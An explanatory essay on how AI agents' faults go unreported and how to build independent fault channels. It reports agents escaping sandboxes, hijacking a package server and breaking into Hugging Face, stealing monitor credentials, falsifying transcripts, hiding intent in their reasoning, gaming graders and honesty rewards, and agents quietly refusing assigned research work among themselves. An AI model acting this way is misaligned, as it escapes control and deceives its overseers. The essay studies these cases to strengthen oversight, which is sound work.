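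Gemini gave an accurate account when asked the right question, so it makes sense to ask that question after every task. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 to answer it. After the model gives its normal answer, it is asked for a *confession*, an account of whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the original answer.

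In the backup example, the agent would keep whatever reward its false summary had earned and receive another for admitting that three files were old. Taking away the first reward when the agent confessed would teach it to keep quiet. The method relies on honesty being the easiest way to satisfy the second grader.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) reports that, across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of misbehavior that went unreported is higher. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have concealed or overlooked 22% of its misbehavior. The paper also finds that the model often confessed honestly even without training, which improved its honesty only modestly.

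A confession can't cover a fault that the model hasn't detected. For example, an agent that mistakenly counts last week's files as a backup won't report the error. The grader also needs accurate information about what happened, or it may reward a plausible confession instead of an honest one.

An agent can also report too many faults. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, during training, exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The model had also begun to address notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the training tasks. Too many admissions, like too many alarms, make it hard for a reader to pick out the real faults. If an agent misbehaves in 2% of tasks and confesses to 80% of this misbehavior, but also confesses to something in 10%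 of the tasks where it behaved well, only 14% of its confessions reflect real misbehavior.

Another approach is to train models not to act covertly. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research taught models to reason from written rules against covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The models also recognized more often that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

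### Three incidents at Anthropic

In 2026 an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging this employee's AI use or monitoring it automatically. According to ai.rud.is, outdated instructions led the agent to start helper agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The missing jobs were the first sign of a problem.

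Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That may well be true, but the company has no record to check it against. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the helpers, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

*Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes another case, in which agents recorded what they were doing in a place no person was checking. Researchers had asked a group of agents to find training data that could make a model misbehave and that human reviewers would probably miss. One agent wrote in the group's shared notebook that it was uncomfortable with helping to get around safety monitoring, and other agents read the note and also declined. The scores that tracked their work looked normal, and three days passed before a person noticed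 the slow progress and found the refusals.

The agents' objection was arguably reasonable, and telling the researchers about it on the first day would have been a good fault report. Instead, they raised it only with other agents, and the scores didn't measure whether any agent had refused. Anthropic called the episode concerning because a similar pattern could do more harm if it became widespread.

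In the third incident, in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so the police had a record of it but little reason to ask who had sent it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers the dispute that followed, in which the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

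Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several kinds of unintended action, including a sensitive form wrongly submitted to a real website, which is apparently the same case. Anthropic judges that these actions had minimal impact and has notified the government agencies involved. The two months include the time it took to notice the tip and the time it took to tell the police, and better monitoring would shorten only the first.

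### Searching the logs afterwards

Even a complete log is of little use until someone reads it. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a serious incident of its own, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. It found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

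An AI agent searching Anthropic's transcripts missed one set. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found this set in August, while assembling material for METR, and that it contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic therefore found the evidence about seven months after the case occurred, and only because it was preparing to show its records to another organization.

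Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence about this kind of incident, although a Claude model may overlook the same things as the Claude models it is checking. The search was also not designed to find misconduct that leaves no trace of internet access.

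### How OpenAI missed its agents' break-in

The incident that prompted Anthropic's search began in OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI trains and tests agents in *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments that limit what a program can reach. Agents in different sandboxes were not supposed to communicate, but many used the same internal server, Artifactory, to install software packages. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to answer them.

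The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The May activity took place mostly during training, and the July activity during ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit weaknesses in software.

| Date in 2026 | Agents | People at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Leave the first note | No known reaction |
| 26 May | Reach the internet through the package server | At about this time, an internal team sees notes and forbidden internet access |
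| 26 June | Gain administrator rights on the server | No known reaction |
| 27 June | Probe the internal network | An alert arrives; responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overload the server until it fails | Another alert; responders find the takeover and shut the server down |
| 7 July | | Security tests resume |
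| 8 July | Reach the internet again and set up a new message board | No known reaction |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face, looking for help with their test | No known reaction |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announces a break-in; OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Gain control of an OpenAI computing cluster | An alert about unusual use of credentials starts an investigation |
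| 20 July | | Investigators link the agents to Hugging Face and begin containment |

Sixty-eight days passed between the first note and the alert of 19 July. People or monitoring tools had noticed something in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, so detection was only part of the problem. The June responders knew about the message board, but the leaders of the 5 July response were unaware of it, or at least of what it meant. They treated the event as a break-in on one server. Staff repaired the server, which happened to erase the agents' notes, and the tests resumed two days later.

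The decision on 27 June is easier to understand given that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so the staff expected to see some signs of an attack. Expected activity can set off an alarm during a hacking test, just as a patient brushing his teeth can set off a hospital monitor. Still, stopping the test then would have interrupted the agents two weeks before they entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

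OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company says the current version of its monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the comparison favors the current version because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve detection of this kind of behavior. The June alert had also reached people, who let the test continue. Under the new rules, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

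The agents reported nothing. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Some refused to join and wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explanatory website, three considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried. An agent in a sandbox may have no obvious way to reach a person except through its final answer, which often goes only to an automatic grader.

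The break-in also threatened the tools meant to detect it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified, all on a small scale. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The public accounts don't make clear whether the two statements refer to the same records or the same attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to check it.

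METR's evidence also has limits. Its researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

### When training grades the reasoning

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning works only as long as the agent has little incentive to change what it writes. Suppose an agent cheats on a task and says so in its reasoning. If the scoring program detects this and lowers the reward, the agent can score better in future either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Training favors whichever earns more reward, and on an impossible task, only cheating without mentioning it earns any.

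In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of one kind of cheating on coding tasks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the actions. When the researchers penalized the model during training for reasoning about cheating, it went on cheating in many cases but stopped revealing its intention, which made its reasoning less useful to the monitor.

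Anthropic tries to keep reasoning out of the reward calculation for this reason, but it disclosed in its August 2026 report that reasoning text had leaked into the calculation in up to 5.1% of training episodes for one model. It traced such leaks to several configuration errors in its training software. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the software and added technical safeguards. It also flagged more than 10% of the tasks for various problems and found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated monitors' warnings as false positives.

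The leak's effect on the reasoning is harder to establish. Access to the reasoning does damage only if its content changes the score, and in some of the affected episodes it may not have. But even a small share of episodes could matter if they were the ones in which the model did something its reasoning could expose.

There is some evidence that the written reasoning of recent Anthropic models is less reliable than it looks. 凤凰网 describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to extract data from a web page but was forbidden to use the internet. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the model described its second in its reasoning as a harmless check of the connection. Anthropic decoded the model's internal activity, which indicated that it was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction. A monitor that read only the written reasoning could have missed this.

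Mythos 5 also gave a doubtful explanation in one of the four cybersecurity incidents. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and wrote repeatedly that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the transcript that the internet was real and judged that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the danger clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

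Neither case proves that the leak was to blame, because models' written reasoning was incomplete long before it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Isolating the leak's effect would require comparing two copies of the same model, one trained with the leak and one without.

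Some evidence also counts against a broad loss of faithfulness. OpenAI says its agents were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic graders, and its monitors detected much of the activity when the company ran them afterwards. In the simulated experiment, Gemini wrote openly about keeping its change secret. Both cases involve other companies' models, so they provide little evidence about the effect of Anthropic's leak, but they suggest that reasoning is still worth reading. An admission in the reasoning is strong evidence of misconduct, much stronger than the evidence clean reasoning gives that nothing is wrong.

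### Gaps in coverage or concealment

Most of these failures had ordinary causes. At Anthropic, nobody had logged the agent that deleted the jobs, an incomplete search missed the January incident, and a setting that people had chosen caused the classifier gap. At OpenAI, the reasoning monitors weren't running on the test, and the staff who knew about the message board didn't make the decision about what to do on 5 July. Anthropic reports that in the cybersecurity incidents it assessed, Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions.

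A monitor can miss incidents because it reads too little of the traffic. ai.rud.is notes that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in a category of traffic of which Anthropic's monitor read 0.2%. At that rate, any particular transcript had a one in 500 chance of being read, however good the monitor was at detecting problems. There would have had to be about 350 incriminating transcripts for an even chance that the monitor read at least one.

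But the incidents that companies find are a biased sample of those that occur. Suppose that agents cause 100 incidents and conceal 10 of them, and that a company finds half of the 90 unconcealed incidents and 5% of the concealed ones. It would find 45 unconcealed incidents and, on average, half a concealed one. Concealed incidents would make up about 1% of the incidents it found, although they were 10% of those that occurred.

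Some agents have also tried to conceal things, as the falsified transcripts and Gemini's summary show. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, and says they were targeting the automated graders. This is only partly reassuring, because automated monitors now do most of the reviewing. At Anthropic, for example, people review only about 50 of the agent runs its monitors check each week.

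Closing the gaps in coverage is more urgent, since it would have helped in nearly every case here and doesn't require working out what the agents intended. It would also make concealment easier to study, because a company can look for falsified entries only in logs it has kept. But if the added coverage came from the agents' own summaries and reasoning, it would still depend on what they chose to write.

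## Designing an independent fault channel: a worked example

Suppose the administrator's firm now uses an AI agent to maintain its database of 60,000 customers. The agent merges duplicate entries, corrects addresses and deletes the records of people who have asked to be removed. It runs on the same server as the database, where it can edit files, and it has a database administrator's account because that was the quickest way to set it up. An operations manager bought the agent to save staff time, and his bonus depends partly on how much work it gets through.

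One night the agent concludes that customers who share an address are duplicates, and it merges 3,000 people who live in apartment buildings. Its morning summary lists 3,000 duplicates removed, which looks like a good night's work. The firm has five reporters that might reveal the mistake:

| Reporter | Writer | Who can change its settings | Shared with the agent | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
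| Morning summary | The agent | Operations manager | Judgment, server, mail account | Operations manager |
| Harness log | The harness | Operations manager, agent | Server, settings file | Nobody, unless someone looks |
| Error emails | A script on the server | Operations manager, agent | Server, settings file, mail account | Operations manager |
| Database audit log | The database | Administrator, agent | Server, administrator's account | Administrator, when she looks |
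| Copies of the agent's exchanges | The model company | Operations manager, who chooses how long the company keeps them | Internet connection | Operations manager, on request |

Five reporters sound like plenty, but several single points can each silence more than one of them:

| Single point | Reporters it can silence |
|---|---|
| The server | All except the model company's copies |
| The agent's permissions | Harness log, error emails, database audit log |
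| The settings file | Harness log, error emails |
| The mail account | Morning summary, error emails |
| The operations manager | Morning summary, harness log, error emails, model company's copies |

The agent's permissions are the most worrying entry, because the agent could misuse them without bad intent. If the manager asks it to free disk space, it may well delete old audit logs.

### Removing the single points

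The administrator starts with those permissions. She sets the limit in the database itself, with a new account that can read and change customer entries but can't access the audit settings or the audit log. She doesn't rely on the harness to keep the agent away from the logs, because Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied enforced file access at the same privilege level as they processed incoming text. An attacker who takes over such an agent through a malicious message may be able to lift the restriction too. She also moves the agent to its own machine.

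Next she puts a gateway between the agent and the database. This small program runs on a third machine, passes on the agent's requests, and records each one with the database's reply. The database accepts no other connection from the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should check authorization at each tool call, because an agent may hold a valid credential without having the authority for a particular request. The gateway can make this check as well as keep the record. If it blocks any merge beyond 100 an hour unless a person approves it, it stops the apartment mistake after 100 customers.

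The gateway sends every entry to write-once storage at another company. A monitoring service at a third company checks for a heartbeat from the gateway and sends alarms by text message as well as email, so they can no longer be silenced through the firm's own mail account. A nightly program reconciles the harness log with the gateway's record.

This design would still fail if the program that checks the database also treated people at the same address as duplicates, because it would then approve the agent's work. The administrator therefore adds a cruder check, which counts the customers every night and raises an alarm if the total has dropped by more than 1%. The apartment merge would have cut the total by 5%. This check doesn't depend on how a duplicate is defined, but it would miss a mistake that affected only 500 people.

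That leaves the operations manager. The firm's owner hires an outside IT auditor, who receives the same alarms as the administrator and has to approve any change to the gateway's settings:

| Reporter | Writer | Who can change its settings | Still shared with the agent | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway record | The gateway | Administrator and auditor together | The firm's network and power | Auditor, through the storage company |
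| Nightly count | A program on the gateway's machine | Administrator and auditor together | The firm's network and power | Administrator and auditor |
| Missing-heartbeat alarm | The monitoring service | Administrator and auditor together | Nothing in the building | Administrator and auditor |

A power cut in the building stops both the gateway record and the count, but it also stops the agent and sets off the heartbeat alarm. The original harness log and summary stay in place because the log is still useful for comparison and the summary is still the quickest way to get the agent's own account of what it was doing.

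### Separating protection from control

US federal regulations have required a similar separation in nuclear reactors since 1971. A reactor's control systems adjust its power, pressure and water levels in normal operation, while its protection system shuts it down when a measurement passes a limit. General Design Criterion 24 requires designers to separate the two enough that, if a control component or a component shared by both systems fails, the remaining protection system still meets all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence.

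A shared sensor is dangerous because one fault can both cause a problem and hide it. Suppose a pressure sensor sticks at a low reading. The control system turns on heaters to raise the pressure, and the real pressure climbs. The protection system reads the same sensor, so it doesn't detect the rise.

Protection systems usually have several sensors and shut the reactor down when, for example, any two of them pass the limit. The engineering standards used with the criterion require protection to survive both the fault in the shared sensor and one further random failure:

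| Sensors installed | Left after the shared one fails | Left after a second failure | Can two still trigger a shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | Yes |

A plant with three sensors therefore has to add a fourth or give the control system a sensor of its own.

In the database, a number that both the agent and its checker read can act as the shared sensor. For example, the agent might keep a running total of customers in a table to work out how much work is left. If the nightly check used that table, an error in the total would make both the agent and the check wrong, so the check has to count the entries itself. Criterion 24 limits connections between protection and control but does not ban them, and the firm can do the same. The gateway has to receive the agent's requests, but it can send its record to the storage company over a connection that the agent cannot use.

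### Reporting changes to the reporting

Separation doesn't help if someone has switched the protection off. Technicians at nuclear plants regularly have to do this because they can't test or repair some safety equipment while it is ready to act. Regulatory Guide 1.47, which the US regulator first issued in 1973, recommends that the control room automatically show when part of a safety system is bypassed or deliberately out of service. A written procedure alone is not enough because it relies on the person who made the bypass to record it.

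The guide recommends automatic indication for any bypass expected more than once a year while the plant needs the system. For rarer ones, operators should be able to switch on the indicator by hand. This keeps the display manageable, but someone has to remember to indicate the bypasses that the crew is least used to. Under the regulator's guidance, designers also have to justify any feature that lets an operator cancel a bypass indication.

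A display can also fail at the last stage, when an operator has to see it. When the Three Mile Island accident began in March 1979, two closed valves blocked the emergency water supply to the steam generators for eight minutes. The panel had a light for each valve. The presidential commission reported that a maintenance tag covered one light, but it could not explain why the operators missed the other. It judged that the delay added to the confusion but did not significantly affect the outcome. The regulator later required automatic indication for a group of plants then applying for licenses.

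For the agent, any change to a reporting setting counts as an event, and the notice of it has to travel by a route that the setting does not control. Windows records an entry when someone clears its security log, for example, but puts the entry in the log that was just cleared. An intruder with enough rights can remove the log file altogether. In the firm's design, the gateway sends the notice to the auditor first and makes the change only after the auditor's system has confirmed receipt:

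```
on request to change a reporting setting:
    send_to_auditor(setting, old_value, new_value, who)
    if receipt_confirmed and auditor_approves:
        apply(new_value)
```

An intruder could skip this program and edit the file directly, so the monitoring service also fetches the gateway's current settings every hour and compares them with the last approved version. Linux offers stronger protection with a mode that blocks all changes to the audit rules until the computer restarts. A restart interrupts the heartbeat, so a change made that way is at least noticeable.

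Notices of changes would not have exposed Anthropic's internal-use flag, because it applied to contractor traffic from the start. The auditor therefore also gets a weekly list of everything currently off, muted or excluded. The list describes each item by its effect, because "No logging for 50,000 outside users" would have prompted a question, while the name of a flag probably would not.

### When the fault channel is dead

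One evening the storage company stops accepting the gateway's entries. The agent keeps working, perhaps perfectly, but the firm no longer has an independent record of what the agent does. The agent could stop, continue with reduced powers, or continue as usual while someone receives a warning.

NIST, the US standards agency, covers this choice in SP 800-53, its catalog of security controls. Control AU-5 requires an organization to alert named people within a set time when audit logging fails, and to take any further action it chose in advance. That action can range from overwriting the oldest entries to shutting the system down. An optional enhancement requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a degraded mode with limited functions, unless another way of logging is available. None of NIST's standard baselines includes this enhancement, so an organization must decide for itself whether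 to add it.

Windows has a setting for the strictest choice, called "Shut down system immediately if unable to log security audits". With it on, the computer halts if the security log is full and old entries can't be overwritten. After the restart, only administrators can log on until one of them has dealt with the log and reset the option. Microsoft leaves the setting off by default and warns that an attacker could force a shutdown by flooding the log. Linux lets the administrator choose whether to ignore an audit failure, print a warning or halt the system.

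The better choice depends on the hourly cost of each option. Suppose stopping the agent costs the firm $50 an hour, because staff have to do its work. Limiting the agent to reading entries and preparing changes, without merging or deleting anything, costs $15 an hour in delayed work and avoids 90% of the possible damage. Suppose also the agent makes one serious mistake per 1,000 hours, and a mistake without an independent record costs $20,000 more than one that staff catch the next morning. Carrying on as usual then adds an expected $20 an hour in damage.

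This assumes that the outage and the agent's mistakes are unrelated. If the agent or an intruder may have caused the outage, a serious mistake is much more likely. The last column assumes it is ten times as likely:

| Choice | Cost per hour, unrelated outage | Cost per hour, suspicious outage |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | $50 | $50 |
| Reduced powers | $17 | $35 |
| Continue and warn | $20 | $200 |

With these costs, reducing the agent's powers is the cheapest choice whenever the expected damage from carrying on as usual is between about $17 and $350 an hour. The figures are invented, but the range is wide enough that the firm doesn't need a precise estimate of how often the agent goes wrong. The agent's work only has to divide into a harmless part and a risky part, as it does here.

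Stopping is the wrong response when the system's work can't wait and nobody else can do it. If FirstEnergy's control computers had shut down in 2003 because the alarm program had failed, the grid would have kept running and the operators would have lost their remaining displays too. A ventilator that stopped because its log was full would kill the patient. Shutdown is usually the safe response for a reactor, but the reactor still produces about 6% of its full heat just afterward, so the cooling has to continue. Stopping halfway through a change can also do damage. An agent that halts during a merge may leave a customer with two half-empty entries, so the gateway should let the current change finish or undo it.

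The administrator settles on these rules, which the gateway enforces:

```
if storage is unreachable:
    keep entries on the gateway's own disk
    alert(administrator, auditor)
if storage is unreachable for 1 hour:
    block merges and deletions
if nobody has answered for 4 hours,
or settings have changed without approval:
    block all changes
```

The local disk keeps brief network faults from interrupting the work. A flood of log entries can reduce the agent's powers, but it can stop the agent completely only if the people alerted don't respond for four hours. If the gateway crashes, the agent loses access to the database, which has the same effect as stopping it, so this case needs no rule.

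### What the channel costs

The record takes little storage. If the agent makes 20,000 requests a day and each entry takes two kilobytes, the record grows by 40 megabytes a day, or about 15 gigabytes a year. The greater danger is how the reporter affects the system while collecting data.

On 11 December 2024, a new service for measuring the health of OpenAI's computers took down ChatGPT, the company's programming interface and its video generator Sora. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains that the company runs its services on hundreds of clusters, or groups of computers, managed by software called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a *control plane*, which administers it, and a *data plane*, which serves customers. The new service was supposed to collect detailed measurements of the control plane, but its configuration made every computer in a cluster send requests to the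 control plane, and each request needed more processing in larger clusters.

The load therefore grew with the square of the cluster's size. A cluster of 3,000 computers sends 30 times as many requests as a cluster of 100, and each request takes 30 times as much work, so the total load is 900 times as high. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster without trouble. Before the rollout, it checked whether the service would use too much processor time or memory, but not how much load it would put on the control plane.

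| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 p.m. | The rollout to all clusters begins |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts reach engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | Customers notice the first problems; engineers identify the cause |
| 3:20 p.m. | The rollout is complete |
| 3:40 p.m. | The effect on customers peaks |
| 4:36 p.m. | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 p.m. | The last cluster recovers |

Engineers had an alert before customers noticed anything and knew the cause three minutes later. But to remove the new service they needed the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. They had to shrink clusters, block some requests and add capacity before they could use it again. The programs that served customers also relied on the control plane to find each other's addresses, but they kept copies for about 20 minutes, which hid the damage while the rollout continued.

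OpenAI's promised fixes included rolling out such changes in stages and giving engineers emergency access that works even when the control plane is overloaded. The firm's gateway in this example needs both. The administrator should test the fault channel on a copy of the full database, because a test with 100 customers may not reveal a load that grows with the number of customers. She also needs a way to disconnect the channel without going through the gateway, and using it should send a notice to the auditor.

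The gateway can also fail and interrupt the agent's work. At 99.9% availability, it would do so for about nine hours a year. Each added program also has its own bugs, passwords and updates, and someone has to understand it. For an agent that can only suggest changes for a person to approve, the nightly count and an ordinary backup might be enough.

The privacy cost is harder to estimate. A record detailed enough to undo a wrong merge contains customers' names and addresses, and it remains after the customers have asked for deletion. A log can store hashes instead. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format for agents, requires a hash of the data sent to a tool and aims to keep raw personal data out of the log. With only hashes, an auditor could count 3,000 merges but could not see directly whose entries the agent had merged. Hashes also protect short values poorly. There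 are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, so if a phone number is the only unknown part of an entry, a single modern computer can try them all quickly. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

Sharif also provides for a "tombstone", a record that replaces a deleted entry's content but preserves the hash chain. This allows entries to be deleted while the log stays tamper-evident, but a dishonest operator could use the same legitimate procedure to remove an awkward entry. In the firm's design, the auditor must approve each tombstone, as it must any other change to the reporting.

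The record gives attackers a second copy of the customer database to target, stored in a new place. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), relays a warning from Google that logs are themselves an attack surface and need separate protection. NIST's control AU-9 requires organizations to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorized access, change and deletion. Its enhancements include storage on a separate system and approval by two people for actions such as deletion. If a language model checks the record for faults, a customer could also try to influence the model by typing instructions into an address field.

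### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act is the most prominent legal duty to keep logs of AI systems. According to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, systems the Act classes as high-risk must technically allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. It does not require the logs to be written independently of the system or specify who should receive them.

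Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the automatically generated logs under its control. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Both generally have to keep the logs for at least six months, about half the length of Anthropic's classifier gap.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only tidies a customer database probably won't be high-risk, so the firm would be building its channel voluntarily.

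The Act does name an independent recipient for serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report such an incident to a public authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider must report within 15 days of the date when it, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. According to guidance from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, a deployer that can't reach the provider must notify the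 authority itself.

This chain is weakest at its start, because the deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware, and a provider whose fault channel has failed may never become aware. The provider is also the first to judge whether its own system was to blame. A logging failure is not in itself a serious incident, so a provider can lose months of records without having to report the loss under Article 73.

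The July amendment gives the recipient of incident reports more power for some systems. When the same company makes both the model and the system built on it, reports generally go to the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, which can inspect premises, order companies to retain data and appoint independent experts. These powers help once the office suspects a problem, but they can't recover entries that nobody recorded.

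Technical standards are at an earlier stage. Zhao reviews two NIST drafts from the summer of 2026, one on documentation and one on evaluation. The documentation draft covers data sets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no defined field for an approval step or an execution policy. A draft on agent identity from a working group of the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields include the requested action without details such as an email's recipient. With only those fields, the firm would record "merge" without the two customers' names. Zhao recommends that future guidance require each deployment to name a second writer for every kind of consequential action.

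Three drafts submitted to the IETF differ on who should write the log. Anyone can submit such a draft, and none of the three is a standard. In Sharif's format, which reached its second version in August 2026, the agent produces the records and can sign them with its own key, which protects them against outsiders but not against the agent. In Hood's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own history. This protects against the agent more than against the company, since a company that ran both the agent and the logging platform would control both keys. Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, objects to logs under the operator's control and proposes that an independent party hold the records.

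### Who receives the reports

Bengio and colleagues make an agent's developer responsible for building its log and the deployer responsible for configuring it. This division of labor is sensible, but the log is most likely to expose the mistakes of those same two parties. Most of the rules and drafts give much more detail on how to protect a record than on who should read it, and even less on what happens when the reader and the operator disagree.

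That disagreement can decide the outcome. On 27 June 2026, responders at OpenAI knew about the agents' message board, but the test continued. In the firm's case, the auditor might report a suspicious drop in customers while the operations manager replies that the agent is only clearing a backlog. If the manager's word is final, the auditor can't act on the channel's report.

The data protection officer is a useful model. EU law requires many organizations to appoint one to monitor how they handle personal data. The organization may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss the officer for doing it, and the officer reports directly to top management. But the officer advises and has no general power to stop anything. US nuclear plants have a recipient with stronger backing. The regulator stations its own inspectors at each operating plant and can order a plant to shut down.

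The firm's auditor gets a power between these. She can switch the agent to reduced powers through the gateway, and the operations manager can't switch it back. The restriction expires after 48 hours unless the owner extends it, so an overcautious auditor acting alone can delay merges and deletions for at most two days. At $15 an hour, a mistaken restriction costs at most $720.

The owner can still overrule the auditor or end her contract. To make this harder to do quietly, the contract requires 90 days' notice, during which she keeps receiving reports, and a written reason for every restriction the owner lifts early. This is probably enough for a mistake that mainly costs the firm, because the owner bears the loss. But the 3,000 people in the apartment buildings may lose orders or refunds, they have no contract with the auditor, and nothing in the design obliges anyone to tell them.
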